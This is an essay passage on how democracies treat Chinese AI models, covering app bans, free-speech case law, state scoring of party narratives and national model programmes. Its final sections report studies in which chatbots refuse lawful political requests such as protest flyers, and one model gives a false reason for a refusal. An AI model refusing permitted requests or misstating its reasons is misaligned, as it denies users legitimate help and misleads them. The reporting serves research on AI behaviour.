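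A ban on models derived from Chinese ones is hard to enforce, because Chinese companies publish their weights, other companies retrain them under new names, and a supplier several steps later may not know where its model originated. A retrained model may also answer political questions differently from the original. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model that researchers had derived from it answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". The ban makes more sense as a precaution against hidden flaws than as a defence against propaganda, since it would also cover some models that no longer repeat the propaganda.

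These bans do not apply to private use, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. But experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect software firms and cloud providers to follow the government's lead, because avoiding a model everywhere is simpler than excluding it only from what they sell to the government.

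### App stores and the open market

Privacy regulators, rather than security officials, took the measures that affected the public. Italy's authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In spring 2023, the authority had used the same privacy law to force ChatGPT, an American product, offline in Italy for about four weeks. This is good evidence that Italy would have acted against DeepSeek even without an AI race.

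South Korea's privacy commission had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, but people who already had the app or used the website could keep using it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, without their consent. DeepSeek changed its practices, and downloads resumed after ten weeks.

South Korea's intelligence agency had separately complained about DeepSeek's answers. When asked about the origin of kimchi, the chatbot said it was Korean if the question was in Korean and Chinese if the question was in Chinese. The agency publicised the discrepancy, but the privacy commission didn't make changing these answers a condition of the app's return.

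In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act because it sent Germans' data to China. This was an unusual use of a law that regulates online speech, since the complaint was not about the app's output.

The harshest proposal was a January 2025 bill by US senator Josh Hawley that would have banned importing AI technology from China, with penalties of up to twenty years in prison. Read literally, it could have made downloading DeepSeek at home a crime. The bill did not become law. If it had, it would have raised the question of whether Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court first answered in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), a case about a Chinese magazine.

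### Do citizens have a right to foreign speech?

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". To receive an item, the addressee had to return a card from the Post Office. Corliss Lamont, a left-wing American writer, sued when the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese government magazine.

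In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), all eight justices who took part ruled for Lamont. People could still get the magazine by returning a card, which took a minute, but the Court thought that having to ask the government for propaganda would deter them, especially teachers and officials who could lose their jobs. The right at stake belonged to the American reader, so it didn't matter that the publisher was a hostile government with no constitutional rights.

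The right has limits. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom professors wanted to hear. The Court accepted that the professors had an interest in hearing him but let the refusal stand because the government had given a legitimate reason unrelated to his ideas. The official reason therefore matters a great deal, and it was the main issue again half a century later.

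The law challenged in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) required app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Congress's two reasons were that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and could secretly manipulate what they saw. The second reason is close to the one the Court rejected in *Lamont*.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on the first reason alone, protecting data. It assumed that the law burdened speech, but found that on its face the law regulated who controlled the app, not what the videos said. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a middle level of review that requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It found that protecting data met that test and that Congress would have passed the law for that reason by itself.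 It did not decide whether the government may act to stop manipulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that, remarking that what one person calls covert manipulation another calls editorial discretion.

The appeals court had accepted both reasons. It noted that Americans would remain free to read as much Chinese propaganda as they liked, on TikTok under a new owner or anywhere else. This is the strongest reason to think that *TikTok* did not overrule *Lamont*. ByteDance and American investors completed a deal in January 2026, which kept the app available in the United States.

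For chatbots, I expect the choice between the two cases to depend on where the model runs. If a librarian in Ohio uses DeepSeek's app, her questions go to China, and a ban could rest on the reasoning in *TikTok*. If her colleague downloads the weights and runs them on a computer with no internet connection, no data leave that computer. A ban on the download would have to rest on malware, which officials can look for, or on the model's answers. A ban based on the answers would put the colleague in much the same position as Lamont. No court has yet decided whether downloading weights counts as receiving speech.

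The 2024 law probably doesn't apply to standalone chatbots, because it covers apps on which users can see material that other users create. British legislators left much the same gap.

Europe protects the right to receive foreign information more explicitly, but it has also overridden that right more openly. The European Convention on Human Rights protects receiving information "regardless of frontiers". In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik for spreading war propaganda, and an EU court upheld the ban that July. The war prompted the ban, and nobody has extended it to Chinese AI.

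### Scoring a model for party narratives

The American government has used evaluations to object to the output of Chinese models without banning them. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate Chinese models, including for their agreement with Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did.

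Evaluators write politically sensitive questions and list the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that an answer to each might contain. They ask the model the questions in several languages and check which points its answers agree with. An answer that agrees with one of four listed points scores 25 per cent, and the average over all the questions is the model's "CCP alignment score".

The scores were low in absolute terms. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and reported scores of about 7 per cent in English and 26 per cent in Chinese that December. The Kimi test used a larger set of questions, so its scores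 can't be compared with DeepSeek's.

Such a test depends on its list of talking points. In September CAISI described the narratives as inaccurate and misleading, but the December definition counts agreement with talking points and doesn't mention accuracy. Some of the party's claims are true. For example, China has greatly reduced poverty, and a model that says so is agreeing with a talking point. The definition may also miss the crudest form of censorship, because a model that refuses to answer isn't agreeing with any talking point, unless the evaluators count refusals separately.

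A state that scores political answers has, in a narrow sense, begun to define correct ones, because officials cannot mark an answer as misleading without deciding what an accurate one would avoid saying. The same Action Plan told the standards institute to delete references to misinformation from its general guidance on AI risk. So the government thought "misinformation" too political a category for officials to apply to American models, but had the same institute apply a very similar one to Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not present the results neutrally. He announced them as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

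There are good replies. CAISI's list rules out certain claims and allows any other answer, whereas Chinese companies must train their models to give approved answers. The centre publishes its results, anyone can dispute them, and a bad score carries no penalty. Governments may also express opinions about foreign propaganda. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the Justice Department apply the legal term "political propaganda" to three Canadian films, including one on acid rain, because people could still watch them.

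I find these replies convincing as long as nothing depends on the score. They would no longer convince me if an agency refused to buy a model, or a ministry blocked one, because its score was too high. The homeland security order didn't do this. But GSA can already test American suppliers for "unsolicited ideological content", and CAISI has shown that scoring political answers is cheap and easy. An official could score models for other political content just by changing the list.

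So far CAISI seems to be losing interest in scoring alignment. Its 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro reports capability and cost, and its 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reports capability and security, but neither includes an alignment score. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its mandate still includes "malign foreign influence" from rival systems.

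Other democracies run similar tests. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested models linked to ten Chinese companies and raises the concern that Europeans may read Beijing's narratives in a chatbot without knowing that a Chinese model produced them. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau said that five Chinese chatbots gave biased answers, including the claim that Taiwan has no head of state. Both agencies warned the public and left the choice to users.

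### Did the race produce the bans?

On the comparison questions, the bans mostly look different from China's rules. They apply to government agencies and their suppliers, and in Italy and South Korea they applied to DeepSeek itself. They target companies and countries rather than viewpoints, and they don't require approval before a model's release. The penalty is losing a sale or access to a market. Courts can review the bans, though American judges tend to defer to the government on security.

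Among restrictions on Chinese AI, removal from an app store most resembles China's de facto ban on ChatGPT, but the conditions for lifting the two differ. South Korea wanted DeepSeek to change how it handled data, while the Chinese government wants changes to what a chatbot says.

Officials cited data and security as their reasons for the bans, but most of the bans came just after DeepSeek's sudden success, which links them directly to the AI race. If R1 had been mediocre, few people would have downloaded it and governments would not have bothered to ban it. But governments had already imposed similar bans on TikTok, Kaspersky and the telecoms company Huawei, none of which was a contender in AI. I think the bans exist because of rivalry with China, and competition in AI mainly explains their timing.

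According to Johnson, American AI companies and the federal government had already accused DeepSeek of systematically distilling American models, which means using their output to train its own. The department could have cited this as a purely competitive motive, but the reasons in the homeland security order concern data and security.

The party-narrative test came from a plan called *Winning the Race*, and no American agency is known to have scored political answers this way before. It is the clearest case in which AI competition itself led a democracy to grade what models say, although there is no evidence that it has changed any model's answers.

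### National models

Governments can also fund a *national model*, an AI model built so that the country does not depend on foreign ones. If the AI race were leading democracies to write values into AI, the funding terms would be a natural place to find them.

South Korea runs the most competitive programme. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build models from scratch, aiming for 95 per cent of the performance of the best foreign systems, and it eliminates teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver's entry reused components from Alibaba's Qwen. Officials based the decision on where the weights came from, not on the model's political content.

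Japan's economy ministry has paid for developers' computing time since February 2024 through a programme called GENIAC, whose terms cover technical goals and sharing results. In early 2025 Itsunori Onodera, a senior member of the ruling party, complained in parliament that DeepSeek described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese. His complaint fits the research that links intolerance to territorial disputes. But he used it to argue for building Japanese AI, and the ministry did not add a condition about such answers to its grants.

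Taiwan has the strongest reason to care about what AI models say. In October 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica, the national academy, released a small model that named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader and 1 October, China's national day, as Taiwan's national day. They had trained it partly on mainland text converted into the traditional characters used in Taiwan, so it gave these answers without any action by Beijing. They withdrew it within days.

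The government's project, TAIDE, had begun that spring. It uses licensed Taiwanese text, and its founders describe it as incorporating Taiwan's language, values and customs. It also started from Meta's Llama, so it reduces dependence on China but not on the United States. The AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, requires the government to improve training data so that models' output shows the nation's multicultural values. Of all the national-model policies in these countries, this comes closest to a legal requirement about values, but it applies only to the government, not to private developers.

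The stated goals of European projects are mostly about language. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, aims to cover all the EU's official languages and comply with EU law. Spain's ALIA covers Catalan, Basque and Galician as well as Spanish. Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus also has a written set of values. Its researchers drafted a Swiss AI Charter, based on traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it to train the model's answers to controversial questions. The charter covers how a model should handle disagreement, for instance by presenting several positions fairly, but not which position it should prefer.

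None of these programmes specifies a viewpoint the way China's rules do. But "values" is a vague word, and it can be unclear when a requirement about local knowledge becomes one about opinion. A Taiwanese model that names Lai Ching-te as president is factually correct, even though Beijing disputes his legitimacy. Requiring the model to argue for Taiwanese independence would impose a party line, and many Taiwanese voters would object. Disputed islands fall somewhere in between. A model's answer can include both Japan's administration of the Senkakus and China's claim to them, but a ministry might well prefer to leave out China's claim.

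National models look mild on the comparison questions. The terms bind only developers who take the money. Nobody needs approval to release a model, although South Korea's officials decide who stays in the programme, and the penalty is losing the funds. The courts would probably help least here, since nobody has a right to a grant and governments have wide discretion over what they fund. The main protection is that anyone who dislikes the national model can use another chatbot. A government would take that protection away if it funded its own model and also removed the foreign competitors, as China does. No democracy has come near that. ChatGPT remained available in South Korea even during the ten weeks without new DeepSeek downloads.

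The race clearly caused most of this spending, since few countries would fund such models if they thought AI unimportant. The link is most obvious in South Korea, which aims to rank in the top three. In Europe, however, the main fear is of depending on American companies. The interest in language also predates the race. Spain began a national plan for language technology in 2015, and its supercomputing centre released a Spanish model trained on the National Library's web archive in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

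## The race as an argument for fewer controls

Competition with China has led governments to fund national models and keep DeepSeek off official devices. It has also led them to drop rules, because companies and politicians argue that any rule that slows a developer helps China. If this argument also removed rules about what chatbots may say, the race would be moving democracies away from Chinese-style state control of information.

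### Win first, tidy up later

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". The idea is that a government should put off its safety rules until its companies have a lead nobody can close, and then write the rules from a position of strength. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds this idea in both American parties and, in a narrower form, in Beijing. For example, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

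If both rivals think this way, each drops its rules for fear that the other will, and both end up less safe. Suppose each government rates the outcome 3 if both keep their rules and 2 if both drop them. If only one side drops them, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each government then scores one point more by dropping its rules, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and get 2 instead of 3. Only an agreement that each side could verify would lead both to keep their rules.

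Most of Abiri's evidence, however, supports a different claim, that deregulating doesn't bring the expected advantage. Deregulating for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty releases remove. He denies all three. On a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If he is right, a government does better by keeping its rules even when its rival drops them, so no treaty is needed.

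I find his claim that leads are short more convincing than his claim that rules cost little. Much of his evidence on cost comes from other industries, such as cars and financial start-ups. He offers one investor survey as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey was about the market for digital assets.

Most of the rules Abiri wants to keep have little to do with opinions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing powerful models before release. But he also wants to keep disclosure rules, markers that show where a picture came from, and legal liability for platforms, as defences against mass-produced disinformation. A civil libertarian who fears state control of information might be glad to lose some of those, and so might see a gain in freedom from deregulation that makes a country less safe by Abiri's standards.

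### From Paris to Congress

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and Fox News (2025) reported that he called for the conference to take on a "deregulatory flavor". He also linked deregulation to free speech. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused foreign adversaries of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech". He promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

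R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of Europe's "speech-limiting" regulation. But Vance began his sentence about censorship by demanding that AI "remain free from ideological bias", and five months later Trump made that demand a condition of federal contracts. Vance had therefore argued against state influence over AI while making a demand that became a new form of it.

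The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asks Congress to stop the federal government from "coercing technology providers, including AI providers" to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. It also asks Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or "dictate the information" it provides. The White House opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI, and it wants Congress to override burdensome state laws so that they don't obstruct the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". AP quoted a statement that the administration was "committed to winning the AI race".

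If Congress passed this, a company could resist a federal official who demanded a different answer about the president. No other proposal connects the race so directly to a limit on state control of information. Its effect on the pressure that American developers already face would be uneven:

- It would probably leave Trump's purchasing condition alone, because refusing to buy a product is not obviously coercion.
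- It would not stop a letter like the one Missouri's attorney general sent about chatbots' rankings of presidents. The ban covers only the federal government, and the framework lets states keep their general consumer-protection laws, which is the kind of law he invoked.
- It might stop the Federal Trade Commission from policing how developers tune their models. A twenty-year order about tuning looks a lot like dictating information, but the agency would answer that it was removing an ideological distortion, not adding one.

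By late November Congress had not passed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn had published a draft law two days before the framework, and the law firm Alston & Bird found that the two mostly shared the same priorities. Although Blackburn's bill promises to protect speech, it would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Without that protection, websites would have a strong incentive to delete anything that might bring a lawsuit.

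### What Europe postponed

The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act banned "nudification" apps and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months later than planned. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

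The delay gives a bank more time to check its credit model but doesn't affect the opinions a chatbot can express. The duties that cover online speech come from a different law, the Digital Services Act, which the amendment left in place. Competition loosened European AI rules, but mostly rules that have no counterpart in China's ideological controls, and the same amendment added a content control.

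The race doesn't fully explain the delay either. Companies were worried about the original date because the technical standards and guidelines they needed weren't ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Some postponement would have been likely even if nobody had mentioned China. Europeans who blame regulation for falling behind often have the United States in mind. In April 2026 *The Economist*, in a passage that Techdirt quoted, attributed Europe's dependence on American technology to "decades of over-regulating". If Europe deregulates to catch up with the United States, it is competing with a country that protects speech more strongly than it does.

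### American pressure on allied regulators

Washington has also pressed its allies to loosen their rules. Just before Christmas 2025, the State Department restricted visas for Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and for several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex" and accused Europeans of coercing American platforms to punish American viewpoints.

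Kaye (2026) replied in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* that Europe has no censorship and does not discriminate between viewpoints. Kaye is a former United Nations expert on freedom of expression, but his claim goes too far, because France's ban on Holocaust denial singles out a viewpoint. The existence of European speech laws doesn't prove Rubio's charge either, because they apply to a post no matter who wrote it and so don't show that anyone set out to punish Americans.

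In July 2026 the dispute moved to trade. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, under Section 301, which lets the United States retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Three days later Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

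Trump threatened the EU with new tariffs over a fine on Google for its search rankings and its limits on steering customers elsewhere. The EU imposed the fine under its competition law, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, and it had nothing to do with speech. The EU published its AI amendment on the same day, 24 July, but had been working on the text since the previous November, so the threat can't have caused the delay.

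This pressure has had little visible effect on content rules. The European Commission opened its investigation of Grok a month after the visa restrictions. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) strengthened the British rules in November, and ministers proposed extending them to standalone chatbots in December. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the regulator had added 450 people since taking on online safety and was moving from writing codes to changing companies' behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

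Pressure may still have worked in ways outsiders can't see, such as by making officials slower to fine an American company. Ofcom's slow case against X might be a sign of that, but a complicated case and a cautious regulator would explain the delay just as well. AI competition also doesn't explain much of the pressure. Rubio objected to how social media posts were treated and Trump objected to fines, and both complaints would exist without a race to build better models.

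### Free speech as an advantage

In the R Street Institute essay that warned Americans against copying China, Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, and Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, make a strategic case for free speech. They see AI as a tool for discovering knowledge, and argue that a government that forces a model to lie or dodge on forbidden subjects makes it less trustworthy on other subjects too. A country that lets rival models compete and criticise one another should therefore end up with better ones.

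Their economic evidence is that 19 of the 25 largest digital technology companies are American. They give much of the credit to the First Amendment and Section 230. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. They also argue that American films and television helped win the Cold War because governments in the Eastern Bloc couldn't keep them out.

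These figures show that America is ahead but not why. The private investment figures leave out the Chinese state's spending, and the United States also has deeper capital markets and better access to advanced chips. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks Europe's technology companies lag behind America's mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and immigration and labour law, and less because of differences in regulation. If she is right, free speech may have contributed to the American lead without being the main cause.

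Lukianoff and Thierer apply their principle to their own side, opposing "a right-coded censorship machine to fight a left-coded one" even though they agree with conservatives that many models reflect elite biases. Because they object to censorship by either party, their essay is a better example of the race pushing against state control than anything officials have said.

### What censorship costs China

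In 2024 there was good reason to think censorship was slowing Chinese AI. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* collected reports that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 questions the model should decline to answer. About half of the questions to decline were about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Removing sensitive material from the training data also took time, and the engineers and computers doing this work weren't available to improve the model.

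Writing the questions is cheap for a large company. If a worker needs five minutes to write and check each one, 70,000 questions take about 5,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Delay is a bigger burden, because leads in this field last for months and regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023. But Abiri notes that eleven companies had approval less than a month after the rules took effect, and that most leading models later got through within weeks. Smaller firms may still wait much longer.

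By late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. Chinese companies got this close with far less private investment and, by an estimate Abiri cites, about a tenth of America's computing capacity. If censorship also slowed them down a lot, the gap should be wider.

The performance of Chinese models doesn't prove that censorship does them no harm. American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on the output of American models, which, if true, could hide the harm. Chinese developers may also have made up for censorship with engineering that would otherwise have put them ahead. But DeepSeek-R1 lost little ability when outsiders removed its political refusals, which suggests that political training and general ability are fairly separate. The claim that censorship damages the whole model looks weak for mathematics and code, but it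 could still hold for history and politics, where a model that has learned to repeat one falsehood may be more likely to repeat others.

China has the heaviest content rules of any major AI power, so its success supports Abiri's argument that rules don't slow developers much and weakens Lukianoff and Thierer's argument that censorship makes models worse. Both arguments could be right only if content rules damage the quality of political answers but don't affect the models' other abilities. In that case, free speech gives Americans chatbots that answer political questions better, but not much of a strategic lead.

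Censorship may even help China adopt AI. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, cites a survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang attributes much of this calm to state control. The authorities deleted a law professor's posts criticising surveillance, for example, and censored articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools. With no independent unions or campaign groups to organise opposition, the state can spread AI through the economy faster. But it also hears less about what goes wrong, so the advantage could become a disadvantage if a widely used system failed.

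Strategic advantage is therefore a risky reason to defend free speech. A politician who defends free speech because it helps win the race has a reason to abandon it if China takes the lead, as Waltz's theory would predict. Lukianoff and Thierer avoid part of this problem by also defending free speech as a civil liberty, which would be worth having even if it put the United States at a disadvantage.

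### Fewer rules, more influence

A government can loosen rules for companies while increasing its influence over their products, because it uses different tools for each, and China was the first to do so. Abiri reports that the final version of its 2023 rules dropped the draft's blanket licensing and an unrealistic demand for truthful output, but kept the requirement on core socialist values. He admits that outsiders can only infer the motive, since Beijing doesn't publish its deliberations.

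| Measure | Looser rules for companies | Effect on what AI may produce |
|---|---|---|
| China's final rules, 2023 | Dropped the draft's blanket licensing | Kept core socialist values and security assessments |
| Trump's order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Set federal agencies against state laws | Led to the trade commission's proposal on accuracy |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Would override burdensome state laws | Would ban federal coercion over content |
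| EU amendment, July 2026 | Delayed high-risk duties | Added a ban on nudification apps |

Deregulation can even strengthen informal pressure. A company that hopes the federal government will exempt it from fifty sets of state laws has a reason to quietly adjust its chatbot to please federal officials. There is no public evidence that any company has done so for this reason.

The competition argument has helped remove some controls on output, though, such as India's short-lived permission rule and the ban on ideological judgments in the General Services Administration's contract clause. The affected companies made the argument in both cases, while officials who invoke the race have usually been trying to remove rules that others made.

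The administration invokes free speech inconsistently. The campaigners who lost their visas were themselves engaging in speech when they urged companies and governments to act against hate and disinformation. Their case resembles that of Ernest Mandel, the Belgian Marxist whom an earlier administration kept out. A ProPublica investigation, republished by Techdirt, found that political appointees at the State Department had considered giving human-rights money to a British free-speech group that had fought bans on "gay conversion therapy". Officials wanted to award at least a dozen grants without the usual open competition. Funding a free-speech group isn't censorship, but choosing recipients by their politics is a strange way to defend open debate.

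Defenders reply that the Biden administration was the real censor. *Initiative #8* (2025), by the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America, is part of a report that counts 57 "censorship initiatives" under Biden. On this view, Trump's officials are undoing existing pressure, and the purchasing order only stops the government from paying for biased models. That is a reasonable defence of the order's two principles, but not of Missouri's letter, which was a complaint about an unflattering opinion of Trump.

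The visa restrictions are easier to defend in Breton's case than in the campaigners'. Unlike them, he had held public power over American companies, and no country has to admit a foreign official whose policies it opposes.

Supporters can also point out that the March framework would bind Trump's own officials, which a government that wanted only to protect its friends would be unlikely to propose. Trump had already signed an order in January 2025 forbidding federal officials to abridge Americans' speech unconstitutionally. But that order gives nobody a right to sue, so a company that officials pressured over its chatbot would still have to rely on the First Amendment. The framework's provision for redress could fill that gap if Congress enacts it.

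## What tests of AI models show

To look for signs that officials are changing what chatbots say, researchers give many models the same political requests and measure how often each one refuses and how far its answers favour one side.

A state can influence an AI model's answers in at least three ways. It can order a company to restrict its model. A company can also restrict the model without an order, to avoid trouble with officials, courts or customers. And a model can learn a government's views from state media in its training data without anyone at the company intending it.

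Legal orders, propaganda absorbed in training and company caution should affect models differently. A legal order should produce refusals on the subjects the law protects, mainly in models from the country that issued the order. The effect of absorbed propaganda should vary with the language of the question, because state media publish mostly in their own country's language. Caution is the hardest to recognise, because a cautious company's model may refuse requests about any country that looks risky.

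### Refusals in Chinese models

The best evidence for the effect of a legal order comes from China. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time.

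Some of the Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese models were much less reluctant to answer questions on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or different customers can't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the test that predated the government's 2023 rules. This suggests that the rules increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference. They don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals. The regulator has come closer to making that claim. After a campaign in spring 2025, it announced that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking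 politically sensitive content.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models' refusals match what the Chinese government fears most. They tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open models. Their main experiment used 216 lawful, nonviolent requests from an imaginary citizen, such as a request for help with a petition. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or invented towns, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Two AI reviewers classified the responses and agreed closely with human coders on a sample of 480.

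The Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about foreign democracies and 29 per cent of those about invented towns. Kimi, for example, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

The Chinese models also refused far more often when the user wanted to organise other people. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests just to express support. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors care more about collective action than about criticism.

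But the models went further than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of requests for criticism that did not involve organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four recognised 95 per cent of this criticism as harmless, meaning that it involved no organising. The refusals probably reflect the caution that leads Chinese companies to go beyond the written rules.

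In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models evaded more and refused less. A test that counts only refusals would miss the roughly 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese that avoided the task without openly refusing it. The figure in English was 2 per cent.

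The experiment shows that mentioning China changes the response, but not whether regulation, training data or company policy is responsible. In a broader comparison by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models seemed to single out political requests more than American models did, by 18 points, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance among eight models.

### American models and foreign rulers

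American models also treat some governments more gently than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes tests of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, and Meta funds the Board through a trust that the company doesn't control.

In March 2026 the Board's researchers made seven kinds of request about the authorities of ten places. They asked for:

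- a protest flyer
- a satirical limerick
- a yes or no on whether the leader had done a good job
- a yes or no on whether there were good reasons to join a protest
- a yes or no on whether to support the leader
- an argument justifying violence
- a limerick endorsing violence.

Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of their rulers, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) don't. Each request targeted an office, a named person, an institution or the government in general, and the researchers repeated it five times. They wrote in English, used an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters.

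That produced 13,524 responses. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal. Software did most of the scoring, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a separate sample of 390.

For flyers and satirical limericks, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about the freer places and 34 per cent of requests about the repressive ones. For opinions they refused 41 per cent in both groups, and for violent material they refused more than 90 per cent in both. The average hides large differences between models:

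| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, repressive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google faces the same foreign laws with both Gemini models, but only the larger one protected foreign rulers. An order to Google from Thailand or Saudi Arabia is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused a request for a flyer, but the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

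The refusals about Taiwan are also hard to explain by law, because it has no enforced ban on criticising its leaders. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other free places. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 47.5 and 7.5 per cent. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a dangerous subject, perhaps because text about it often concerns the dispute with China.

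These results fit company caution better than a government order. Claude Opus 4 wrote that a flyer against the Chinese government could put people at risk. When models advised against protesting in the repressive places, 57 per cent of the explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for the freer places. A company might reasonably want its chatbot to warn a user in Riyadh about prison, but the user in this test was in Australia, where the flyer was legal.

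Claude Sonnet 4 also gave a false reason for refusing. It turned down all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said that it couldn't criticise "any other political leader", but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump.

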